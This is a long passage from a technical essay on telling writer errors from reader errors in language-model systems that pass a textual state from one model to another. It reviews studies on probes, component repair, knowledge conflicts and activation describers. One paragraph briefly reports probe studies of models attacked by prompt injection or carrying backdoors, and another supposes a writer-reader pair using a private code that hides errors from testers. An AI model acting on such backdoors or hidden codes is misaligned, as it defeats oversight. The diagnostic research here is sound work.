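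Measuring the parts separately also carries over, but Beven describes a complication. A model's "soil moisture" may be an average over several metres of ground, while the instrument measures a small sample at one point. The two numbers can differ without either being wrong, because they describe different things. Similarly, if a game engine counts the contents of a closed drawer as "in the room" and the writer doesn't, comparing the two will record a state error when the only difference is in how the phrase is used. The tester has to settle what the words ordinarily mean before counting errors.

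A river model can't correct a wrong input by substituting general knowledge, because it has none. If a rain gauge breaks and records no rain during a storm, the model predicts a falling river. A language model reading a text with a similar error might still predict correctly from what it already knows. A correct prediction after a shift is therefore weaker evidence that a text is true than that rainfall data are accurate.

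## When a shifted input causes a failure, which component is wrong?

A wrong prediction after a shift shows that the pair has a fault, but not whether the fault lies in the writer or the reader. It also doesn't show that their errors cancelled in training.

Consider a second counting pair. Its writer counts the visible items and adds two, because every training room had two hidden items, and its reader takes the number literally. In training, all of this pair's texts were true. In a room with $k$ hidden items, the text is too high by $2-k$, and so is the prediction. The original pair makes exactly the same predictions in every room:

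| Hidden items | Prediction error, both pairs | State error, original pair | State error, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Only the original pair relied on cancelling errors, but no choice of test rooms can distinguish the two pairs by their predictions alone.

### Two unknowns for every equation

In each test condition $i$, the tester observes only the prediction error, which is the sum of a state error and a reader error:

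$$e_i = s_i + r_i$$

With $n$ conditions there are $n$ equations and $2n$ unknowns, so adding conditions never settles the matter. If the reader error is the same number $r$ in every condition, there are only $n+1$ unknowns, and subtracting one equation from another removes $r$:

$$e_i - e_j = s_i - s_j$$

The differences show how the state error changes, but not its level. In the table, the state error falls by one for each extra hidden item in both pairs, and the two columns always differ by two.

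One room in which the tester knows the state error fixes the level. Take a room with nothing hidden. The original pair's text is true there, so $s_0 = 0$ and the whole prediction error belongs to the reader:

$$r = e_0 = 2, \qquad s_k = e_k - r = (2-k) - 2 = -k$$

For the second pair, the text in that room is too high by two, so $r = 0$ and $s_k = 2-k$. One comparison between a text and the facts is enough to tell the pairs apart. This could save a lot of work where checking is slow, for example when a doctor has to read a patient's whole file to judge one summary.

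All of this depends on the reader error staying constant. Strict mediation guarantees this when two rooms produce the same text, the action is the same, and the reader always gives its most likely answer. Suppose the text is "There are five items in the room" both for a room of five items with none hidden and for a room of ten with five hidden. The reader predicts seven both times, so the prediction errors are +2 and −3, and the difference of five comes entirely from the writer.

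When the texts differ, the assumption can fail badly, as it does for the earlier pair whose reader adds two items for each drawer. In a room without drawers, the pair's text is true and its prediction is right, so a tester would conclude that $r = 0$. In a room with three drawers and three items in each, the text's count is nine too low, the reader adds six, and the prediction is three too low. With $r = 0$, the tester would estimate the state error as −3 instead of −9. A room with three empty drawers would have been a better reference, because the reader adds six there too.

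### Checking each component directly

A tester with a simulator can compare every text with the true state and measure the state error without involving the reader. Gao and colleagues made this comparison mechanical by restricting their model's states to lists of facts in the game engine's vocabulary. But a false statement in the text may not have caused the failure, as with the fried cookbook, and the comparison doesn't measure the reader error.

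The tester can measure the reader's error by giving it a true text. The state error is then zero, so any prediction error comes from the reader. In a training room with seven items, the original counting reader would add two to the true count and predict nine, even though the pair had learned to predict such rooms correctly. A true text shouldn't worsen the predictions of a reader that interprets it literally, so this drop in accuracy is a sign of cancelling errors, and it appears without any distribution shift.

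This check also catches the pair that always swaps "locked" and "unlocked", which no change of inputs could expose. Given the true text "The door is locked", the reader swaps the word and predicts that the door will open.

A true text can also worsen predictions simply because its wording is unfamiliar. For example, a list of facts from a game engine may look nothing like the writer's prose. It is safer to keep the writer's text and correct only its false words, here changing "five" to "seven". Even then, testing a single room can mislead, because a reader that has memorised a list of corrections may have none for the true number, and so may take the text literally and predict correctly. Some readers also override a true text because it conflicts with their priors, which is a reader error even if no writer error ever offset it.

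The remaining check gives the writer's text to an independent reader. For the training room with seven items, a literal reader given "five" predicts five, so its prediction error equals the state error of −2. A low score could also mean that the independent reader is weak. Dingeto ruled this out by checking that true claims kept their effect.

### The text-by-reader grid

The checks work best together, with each text going to each reader. For the original counting pair and rooms of seven items, the results are:

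| Text | Reader | Training room, two hidden | New room, five hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's | Trained | 7 (right) | 4 (−3) |
| Writer's | Independent | 5 (−2) | 2 (−5) |
| True | Trained | 9 (+2) | 9 (+2) |
| True | Independent | 7 (right) | 7 (right) |

In the new room, the independent reader's error on the writer's text gives the state error, −5. The trained reader's error on the true text gives the reader error, +2. The two errors add up to the observed error of −3.

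The combination of a true text and an independent reader is a control. If that prediction is wrong, the text may have no room for the necessary fact or the independent reader may be too weak, and the other results are hard to interpret. When the control is right, the main patterns are:

| Writer's text, trained reader | Writer's text, independent reader | True text, trained reader | Likely explanation |
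|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The writer is at fault |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The trained reader is at fault |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both are at fault |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Their errors cancel |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The trained reader can work around a bad text |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The trained reader has trouble with the writer's wording |

In the fifth pattern, the trained reader may be falling back on general knowledge. Or it may have learned a private code that uses odd words for some facts without changing what ordinary words mean, so it can read both the code and plain English. If all four predictions are right, the text may be fine, or both readers may be ignoring the same false statement.

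The table assumes that the reader makes the same error on a true text as on the writer's text. This holds for a reader that always adds two, but not for one that adds two per drawer if the true text leaves out the drawers. If the state error and the reader error don't add up to the observed error, the reader's error differs between the two texts.

### A writer at fault

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, applied part of this grid to cooking games in TextWorld. The player must find the ingredients and prepare them as the recipe requires, and one wrong cut or cooking method loses the game. At each step, a writer updates a short text, and a reader chooses the next action from that text, the goal and the current observation. Shen and Li froze the reader, a trained model with 4 billion parameters, and varied the text.

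The reader won 97.8% of 45 validation games when given the full history, and between 97.8% and 100% when given a short text made from the game's true facts. It won at most 11% when given texts of up to 128 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) from untrained writers. The reader could play the game, and the true facts took only about 47 tokens, well within the limit, so nearly all of the drop in win rate came from the writers.

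They also measured the loss at individual decisions, using how little probability the reader gave to the correct action. To separate a short text's unavoidable loss from the writer's poor choices, they had the untrained writer summarise the whole history eight times and kept the summary that best supported the correct action. If $L$ is the reader's loss with a given text, then

$$L(\text{writer's text}) - L(\text{history}) = \underbrace{L(\text{best summary}) - L(\text{history})}_{\text{budget loss}} + \underbrace{L(\text{writer's text}) - L(\text{best summary})}_{\text{write-time regret}}$$

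With the 128-token limit, the budget loss was close to zero, between −0.14 and 0.23 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The language-model writers' regret averaged between 0.5 and 1.7 nats, and it tended to grow when they had to preserve facts through more rewrites.

The true text helped enormously here, which is the opposite of the counting pair's result. A learned correction would be surprising, because the reader had trained on several kinds of text and on full histories, not with one writer. The main problem was also missing facts rather than false ones. The grid can't distinguish the two, so the tester still has to compare the text with the facts.

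Shen and Li's results also show that it matters when the tester supplies a better text. They took 200 points in the games, generated eight candidate texts at each, and played on from every candidate. One score, computed by giving the reader the candidate followed by the raw observations since, had a correlation of at most 0.07 with winning. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the writer first rewrote the candidate at every later step, as it would in the real game. A text that is good early in the game may therefore be poor by the time the reader needs it. To test the reader alone, the tester has to supply the true text immediately before the prediction.

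A second reader, based on Phi-4-mini, won only 77.8% of games with the full history. If a reader like this failed on a writer's text, we would need its score with the true text to tell how much of the failure was due to the reader.

### A sound state and a faulty reading

The opposite fault also occurs, at least inside language models. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) trained probes, small programs that extract information from a model's activations. When the input is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes recover the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They detect the names and occupations separately, then identify which ones the model has linked.

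The experimenters used the probes in three settings where models answer unfaithfully: prompt injections (instructions planted in the input), backdoors (hidden triggers trained into the model), and gender bias. In all three, the model's answers departed from the input, but the statements recovered by the probes still matched it. This suggests that the model had a correct internal description and failed to use it properly. A tester who looked only at the answers might have concluded that the description was wrong.

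The probes were trained on simple templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. However, Feng and colleagues validated them only on a fixed set of relations and properties, which is much easier than checking free text. The recovered state is also not a textual state, so a writer that put it into words could still introduce errors.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the two kinds of fault separately as a model reasoned. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and received the full map as text at each step. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief about its situation, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible next state.

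Let $q$ be the estimated belief, $s$ a possible state, $a$ the chosen action and $V(s,a)$ the inferred value of the state that follows. The expected loss from the choice splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a'}V(s,a') - V(s,a)\Big] = \underbrace{\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a')]}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

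The belief–action gap is zero if the action is the best one given the belief. The other part is what the model could gain by resolving its remaining uncertainty.

Over 3,194 decisions, the total loss fell from 0.681 to 0.582 after reasoning. The belief–action gap fell much more, from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The estimated belief had become less precise, but the actions fitted it better. In situations the probes weren't trained on, these changes nearly offset each other, and the total fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

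In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These look like pure reading failures, but the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't used when choosing the move.

The split also can't detect a confident false belief. If the model is certain of a wrong location and acts sensibly on that belief, both parts are zero. Okcu and colleagues partly addressed this by examining only the 2,465 decisions where every probe's answer was correct, and found that the gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. The inferred values also predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, so part of the gap may reflect a poor estimate of what the model was pursuing. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

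### Can a repair identify the culprit?

Engineers often look for a faulty component by improving one and checking whether the system improves. When errors cancel, this test can point to the wrong component. In the new room with five hidden items, replacing the faulty counting reader with a literal one changes the prediction error from −3 to −5. The counting reader was wrong, but its error had been offsetting part of the writer's.

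Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, described this problem in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the image, a language model turned the words into possible captions without access to the image, and a ranker chose one. To simulate a better component, paid workers corrected its output by hand, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected version. The table gives the share of 1,000 images with a satisfactory caption:

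| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, though the 0.7-point drop amounts to only seven images. In one photograph, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After a worker corrected the list, the caption mentioned a person who wasn't there, because the language model gave too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. This suggests that the language model couldn't handle an unusual true description. That is a simpler problem than the one Nushi and colleagues warn about, in which a component tuned to suppress earlier errors may fail when those errors disappear. They recommend testing corrections both separately and together,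 since two linked components may improve only when both change.

Five years later, Wu and colleagues divided the loss in such systems into three parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model and $w$ the later one. Let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to the whole task, $w^\dagger$ the best possible later model given $v$'s output, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best one of the type the engineers are using. With $\ell$ as the average loss, the system's avoidable loss is

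$$\underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

The upstream error is the error that would remain even if the later model were ideal. The approximation error comes from the later model being too simple, and the estimation error comes from it having too little data or imperfect training. This decomposition can help engineers decide what to rebuild but, like Tavakoli and Bose's, it doesn't measure whether the message between the models is true.

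Their main experiment used a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and then detects cars. A new depth model lowered the average error in depth estimation from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 after retraining on the new model's output (higher is better). The same type of detector scored 68.06 with true depths, so better depth information could have helped.

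The new model was more accurate on average, but only because it improved within 20 metres. It was less accurate further away, where most of the cars were, so Wu and colleagues think the upstream error increased. The improvement could therefore backfire without any errors cancelling. The result with true depths was a better guide than the result with partly improved ones, which is also why the grid uses a true text instead of a somewhat better one.

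### Correction examples that made an agent worse

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) argue that the component most responsible for a failure can be the worst one to correct. They built a customer-service agent from four calls to a language model. A rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner interprets it, a router picks a tool such as "cancel order", and a generator writes the reply.

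Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied an ideal output for each module. A judge model then scored how far each real output fell short, from 0 to nearly 1, and a failure index combined these scores:

$$F = -\sum_i \log(1-\text{shortfall}_i)$$

One experiment on 500 tasks, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent, replaced one module's output at a time with the ideal version and reran the later modules. Replacing the router's output reduced the index (lower is better) the most, by 1.02, compared with 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the generator and 0.36 for the rewriter.

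They then tried to improve each module by adding five examples of its past mistakes to its prompt, each with the correct answer. The table shows how the index changed on new tasks, from starting values of about 3.5 to 3.7:

| | gpt-4o-mini | Qwen3-32b | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the router | +0.243 | +0.683 | −0.013 |
| Examples for the rewriter | −0.191 | −0.659 | −0.402 |
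| Perfect router outputs | −2.007 | not tested | −1.795 |
| "Compensator" cases at the router | 98.2% | 96.0% | 0% |

The correction examples harmed the agent in the two models with many "compensator" cases, which Yoon and Kim define as those where a later module absorbs errors from earlier ones. On their account, modules adapt to the usual mistakes in their inputs, and correcting the bottleneck disrupts that adaptation.

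However, the formal definition of a compensator measures something different, because it compares two runs in which all the earlier modules have ideal outputs. In one, the router responds to these better inputs, and in the other its old output stays in place. The router counts as a compensator if responding to the better inputs improves the result, as it should for any competent module. Given the true text, the counting reader would change its correct prediction of seven to nine, so Yoon and Kim's scheme would label it an "amplifier". With gpt-4o-mini, only 2 of the 500 router cases were amplifiers, along with 40 of the planner cases.

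One of those 40 does look like a correction. A customer asked to cancel one order and change the address on another. The planner labelled the request a modification, but the router still chose the cancellation tool. The planner's explanation also mentioned a cancellation, though, so the router could have got the right answer from there.

The result with perfect router outputs is also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If later modules depended on the router's mistakes, removing them all should have done harm, yet the index improved more than with any other change. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the index includes the router's own shortfall, which is zero when its output is perfect. Other repairs to the router, including new instructions written by GPT-5 and a stronger model, had almost no effect, so the harm was specific to the correction examples.

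A simpler explanation is that the examples misled the router. With gpt-4o-mini, the agent's first choice of tool was right in 37.8% of tasks before the change and 33.3% after it. With Qwen3-32b, where the examples came from gpt-4o-mini's mistakes instead of Qwen3-32b's, the figure fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. The router picks the tool before the generator writes a reply, so a generator that had adapted to the router's errors can't have caused these wrong choices. The examples might still have disrupted the way the router handled the planner's errors.

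Yoon and Kim acknowledge that they haven't established a causal mechanism. Their measure of adaptation comes from the same interventions as their diagnosis, and the evidence linking adaptation to harm comes from three models. The modules were also separate prompted calls with no joint training, so they couldn't have learned to correct one another as a writer and reader trained together can.

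## Can the reader's general knowledge hide state errors on unfamiliar inputs too?

A reader with enough general knowledge may never make the wrong prediction needed to start tracing a fault to the writer or the reader. Suppose the counting pair enters a new kind of room, which contains a complete chess set with five of its pieces in a closed drawer. The writer counts only the pieces in view, so the textual state is "There is a complete chess set of 27 pieces in the room." The reader's learned correction would give 29, and this wrong prediction should expose the pair's errors. But any modern language model can recall that a complete chess set has 32 pieces, and a reader that relies on this fact will correctly predict 32 despite the error in the state.

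Here general knowledge makes the reader's error follow the writer's. The argument that cancellation should fail on new inputs assumed that nothing would do this. With five pieces in the drawer, the two errors are −5 and +5, and with nine they would be −9 and +9. The room is new to the pair, but the reader already learned about chess sets in pretraining, the earlier and far larger stage in which a language model learns from general text. An independent reader would probably make the same repair, so all four predictions in the text-by-reader grid could be right.

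### How much the text has to supply

Strict mediation doesn't prevent this, because withholding the history from the reader doesn't remove what pretraining left in its weights. Only what is specific to this particular history has to come through the text, and how much that is depends on the environment:

$$\underbrace{I(o;h\mid a)}_{\text{what the history adds}} = \underbrace{I(o;\hat s\mid a)}_{\text{supplied by the text}} + \underbrace{I(o;h\mid \hat s,a)}_{\text{missing from the text}}$$

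The left side is how much the history $h$ helps to predict the observation $o$ for someone who already knows the action $a$ and how such environments usually behave. Suppose the action is "switch on the kettle", and the water boils 95% of the time, while in the other 5% the kettle is empty and nothing happens. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so a reader with the right general expectations loses at most that much by ignoring the text. For a key that could be in any of twenty drawers, the history may provide up to 4.3 bits.

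Good predictions about kettles are therefore weak evidence that the text is correct, even when the kitchen, the kettle and the player's goal are all new to the pair.

### A simple model of substitution

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much substitution can hide. Suppose the reader answers from its own knowledge with probability $L$ and follows the text otherwise. The text leads to the right answer with probability $p$, and the reader's knowledge does so with probability $q$. Accuracy is then

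$$A = (1-L)\,p + L\,q$$

With $L = 0.8$, the results are:

| | Text right 50% of the time | Text right 30% of the time | Text always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts, $q = 0.95$ | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Invented world, $q = 0.05$ | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

On familiar facts, the text gets much worse between the first column and the second, but accuracy falls only from 0.86 to 0.82. Detecting a drop that small would take about 1,300 test cases per condition, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm. If the reader always followed the text, accuracy would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and about 90 cases per condition would be enough.

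In an invented world, the reader's general knowledge misleads it instead of helping. Accuracy is only 0.24 even with a perfect text, because the reader keeps answering from facts that don't apply there. A tester who saw accuracy fall from 0.86 to 0.24 might well blame the writer, even though its text had improved.

A tester who knew $L$ and $q$ could easily solve for $p$, but the answer is very sensitive to $L$. For an accuracy of 0.82 and $q = 0.95$, the formula gives $p = 0.43$ if $L$ is 0.75, 0.30 if $L$ is 0.80, and 0.08 if $L$ is 0.85.

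A better approach is to measure $L$ by giving the reader a true text and then a deliberately false one for the same case. In this model the difference in accuracy is $1-L$, whatever $q$ is. The difference is 0.20 both on familiar facts (0.96 − 0.76) and in the invented world (0.24 − 0.04).

Lek and colleagues used a similar control for descriptions of activations. A separate reader answered 79% to 86% of their classification questions correctly using descriptions from Anthropic's released pairs, but some of that could be good guessing. They therefore also compared the probability of the right answer given a passage's own description with its probability given the description of a closely related passage with a different answer. For example, Alice might lend Bob a book in one passage, and Bob might lend Alice one in the other. A description that mentions only a borrowed book would give no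 advantage on this measure, however well the reader guesses. In the pairs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the advantage of the right description rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats early in joint training. So the reader was using specific information from the text as well as what it already knew.

The calculation treats $L$ as fixed, but it won't be for real readers. A reader's choice between the text and its own knowledge matters only when the two conflict. A very capable reader might follow every true text and override only the false ones. If its knowledge were as reliable when the text is false as it is overall, its accuracy would be $p + (1-p)q$, which falls from 0.975 to 0.965 as $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This reader would hide the writer's errors almost completely, and it would also do well in an invented world whenever the text was true.

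### Describing people who don't exist

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for substitution with facts that general knowledge can't supply. One language model (the target) processes a sentence, and a second (the describer) receives the target's activations and answers questions about them. The describer has the reader's role but receives activations instead of text.

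The first test used a standard benchmark, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained describer based on Llama 3 averaged 0.64. The same base model, given the original sentence and no activations, also averaged 0.64. With Ministral as the base model, the version without activations did better, at 0.68 against 0.61. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the describer learned anything about the target.

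Li and colleagues then made up 72 people and trained target models on 500 biographies and interviews about each. Every person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The target then processed only the words "My name is" and a name, and the describer had to supply the rest. The table gives the trained describer's accuracy on the person's country for three versions of the data:

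| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.72 |
| Facts shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.03 |
| Invented names and facts | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0.00 |

The 0.72 may overstate how well the describer read the target, because the describer could apparently guess a country from the name. It kept doing so after the facts were shuffled and no longer matched the names. Li and colleagues scored its answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, which that target had never learned, and 94% of the countries matched. Only 36% of sports and 3% of drinks matched, since a name hardly reveals either.

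They also tried the reverse, teaching invented facts to the describer but not to the target. A faithful describer would have had none of these facts to report, but this one gave the invented answer for 45% of favourite foods and 12% of countries. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so 12% may be little better than guessing, but guessing is a harder explanation to accept for the 45%.

Failure on invented facts has other possible causes. The target had learned the facts, since it recalled 86% of the countries when prompted directly, but its activations may not have contained them in a readable form while it processed a bare name. In a related experiment, a simple probe trained on the target's activations identified only 18% of countries, so there may have been little information for the describer to read.

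Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the shuffled test in *Activation Oracles*, with describers trained on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy over all six kinds of fact was about 14% for open models, where an untrained describer scored 5%, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Better training therefore recovers some facts that the name doesn't give away. They also found that the targets' performance depended on how a question was asked. The targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

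The 94% match with facts the target never learned is the clearest sign of substitution. It is less certain how far this applies to textual states, because a describer that can't extract a fact from an activation has little choice but to guess, while a reader given the sentence "Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria" can copy the answer.

### Text that contradicts what a model knows

In a separate line of research, experimenters give models a written statement that conflicts with their stored knowledge and record which one the models follow. These experiments come close to measuring $L$ directly.

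Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The table shows how often the models gave the answer from memory, and how strongly this went with model size (a rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always did it more):

| Type of fact | Answer from memory | Correlation with model size |
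|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital city | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 7% | 0.81 |

Some of the figures are low because the models couldn't supply the true answer, not because they followed the text. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no true answer to substitute. Languages and capitals are a fairer test, because all but the smallest models could name at least 85% of them. Even there the rates differ by almost a factor of two, so the same pair could seem much more truthful when tested on one kind of fact than on another.

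Size is not a reliable guide to how many errors a reader will hide, although the correlation with size suggests that a larger reader would hide more. Training base models into assistants raised the use of memory by 21 percentage points in the Ministral-3 family and lowered it by 13 in the Qwen3 family. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) also found larger differences between model families and generations than between sizes. Perez gave models a short brief of figures about a city neighbourhood and then made a false claim that the brief contradicted. Perez labelled every statement in the models' answers by source as well as accuracy, because an accuracy score doesn't show whether a model used the brief or ignored it and happened to be right.

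Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question to begin with "Of course" changed how often the answer came from memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it made all 31 models more likely to follow the text, typically by 19 points. A reader may therefore substitute its own knowledge more often when the state is a list of bare facts than when it is flowing prose, and a tester who reformats the state may unintentionally change $L$.

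### Models that follow the text

More capable models often accept a false text almost without exception. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. A single sentence gave a wrong answer, for example by naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model adopted it:

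| Model | False sentence alone, well-known facts | After the model had given its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so 100% of the time. The same model can therefore have an $L$ close to 0 or close to 1, depending on what its prompt asks for.

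The first column is the closest match for strict mediation, in which the reader has no earlier answer of its own. It suggests that substitution would be rare in most of these models. But without any document the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer to substitute. The questions were also about isolated facts, and nothing else in the prompt conflicted with the false sentence. A state error usually appears among true statements that may conflict with it.

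This difference probably matters a lot. Jeripity Venkata uses it to explain two older results that seem contradictory. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their original answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the whole passage was fluent false evidence, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. A writer that gets one fact wrong produces a passage more like the first kind. In the chess example, the words "a complete chess set" let the reader reject the number 27.

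In *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 76.0 when the original passage supported the answer and 56.9 when a name in the passage had been replaced. The score measures overlap with the answer in the passage, so some of the drop may come from answers that are only partly right.

Lee and colleagues also found that replacing the passage with an unrelated one moved the choice between the two answers about seven times as far as reversing the instruction to use the passage. The instruction's smaller influence can still decide the outcome, so this result need not conflict with the large effect of instructions in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. Reversing the instruction moved the choice by between 1.4 and 8.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by 4 to over 4,000. When Lee and colleagues amplified both influences as the model generated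 its answer, the score on the altered passages rose from 56.9 to 64.9, which still left more than half of the gap.

### Restating false data

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, expected a strong conflict between models' knowledge and their input data but found very little. They gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences that expressed them. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped in from elsewhere, and some used invented names. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list. Sentences based on the false lists scored only 0.049 lower than those based on the true ones, and sentences based on the invented lists scored 0.030 lower. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

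There are two reasons not to expect the same from a reader in a world model. First, the models knew little about these subjects. Even the best one correctly labelled a list as true, false or invented only 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Second, restating a fact requires no prediction, but a reader has to predict what happens next, so its expectations about the world have more opportunity to interfere.

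Kochelka and colleagues told the models to preserve all values exactly, but substitution did occur in individual cases. When one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

The choice of judge changed the result more than any instruction did. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty for false data was 0.177, more than three times as large, although this judge agreed less well with human ratings. If a tester asks a language model to compare textual states with the facts, the model's own knowledge or expectations could similarly affect which errors it finds.

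### Altered rules in older models

In earlier work, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) studied a related question about rules instead of facts. They took 11 tasks that language models did well on and changed the usual conditions. One task was to add numbers in base 9, where the digits run only from 0 to 8, so that 15 + 14 is 30. A model that answers 29 has added in base 10 instead. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, or a chess opening with the knights and bishops swapped.

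GPT-4 and the other models of that time usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how a current reader would do. The simple comprehension check that Wu and colleagues included for each new rule, such as asking which number comes next in base 9, is still useful. A model that fails the check may not have understood the rule at all, whereas one that passes it and then fails the task has understood the rule but can't apply it reliably. The same check would help with a true but unusual textual state. If the text is "In this castle, turning a key clockwise unlocks every door except the red one", the tester can first ask the reader which door is the exception.

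In the task closest to reading a textual state, Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, then asked whether a conclusion followed. A reader that answers from general knowledge will make mistakes here even though the text contains everything it needs. This is the invented-world problem from the calculation, in which a reader's errors can make a perfect text look flawed.

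### Should a reader repair false text?

If someone only wants accurate predictions, a reader that corrects for false text is better than one that follows it. In the calculation, the text was right 30% of the time and the reader's knowledge was right 95% of the time. The reader scored 0.82, while one that always followed the text would have scored 0.30.

Ideally, a reader would override the text only where its own knowledge is more reliable. Fouilhé and colleagues note that models should resist false information that an attacker plants in a prompt, but that facts also change. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final may have learned that Argentina are the champions, and it should accept a text reporting that Spain beat them.

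Training for accurate predictions pushes the reader in this direction, and it also weakens the pressure on the writer to be truthful. Both effects follow from the same formula:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial L} = q - p, \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial p} = 1 - L$$

The first expression is positive wherever the reader's knowledge is more reliable than the text, so the score improves when the reader relies on that knowledge more often. The second is how much the score rises when the text improves. With $L = 0.8$, this is a fifth of what it would be with a reader that always followed the text. If $L$ varies by subject, training rewards the writer least for accuracy about the facts that the reader can supply itself, so errors may accumulate where they are hardest to detect. This is a prediction from a very simple model, and nobody seems to have tested it on a jointly trained pair.

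How much harm a hidden error does depends on who else uses the text. A person who plays chess would notice that a complete set can't have 27 pieces and would correct the number as the reader does. But many people don't know the date of the Battle of White Mountain, and if the system's predictions about it were always right, they would have little reason to doubt a text that placed it in 2013.

Substitution can also stop people from correcting the system. Suppose a teacher edits one of Berthon and van der Schaar's student summaries to add a misconception that an otherwise excellent student has. The text is now more accurate, but if the reader has learned that excellent students don't make that mistake, it will keep predicting right answers.

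## How should test inputs be chosen?

The chess set was new to the writer and reader as a pair, but the reader's pretraining had covered chess sets. A tester therefore has to consider both whether an input is new to the pair and whether the reader's pretraining covered it. The table gives an example of each combination and what the pair's prediction would show.

| | Familiar to the reader's general knowledge | New to the reader's general knowledge |
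|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the pair** | A closed fridge, in a game where the pair trained on fridges. A right prediction shows almost nothing about the text. A wrong one means the pair hasn't learned its training task. | A training room with two hidden items. A right prediction could come from a true text, a code or a learned correction. A wrong one again means poor training. |
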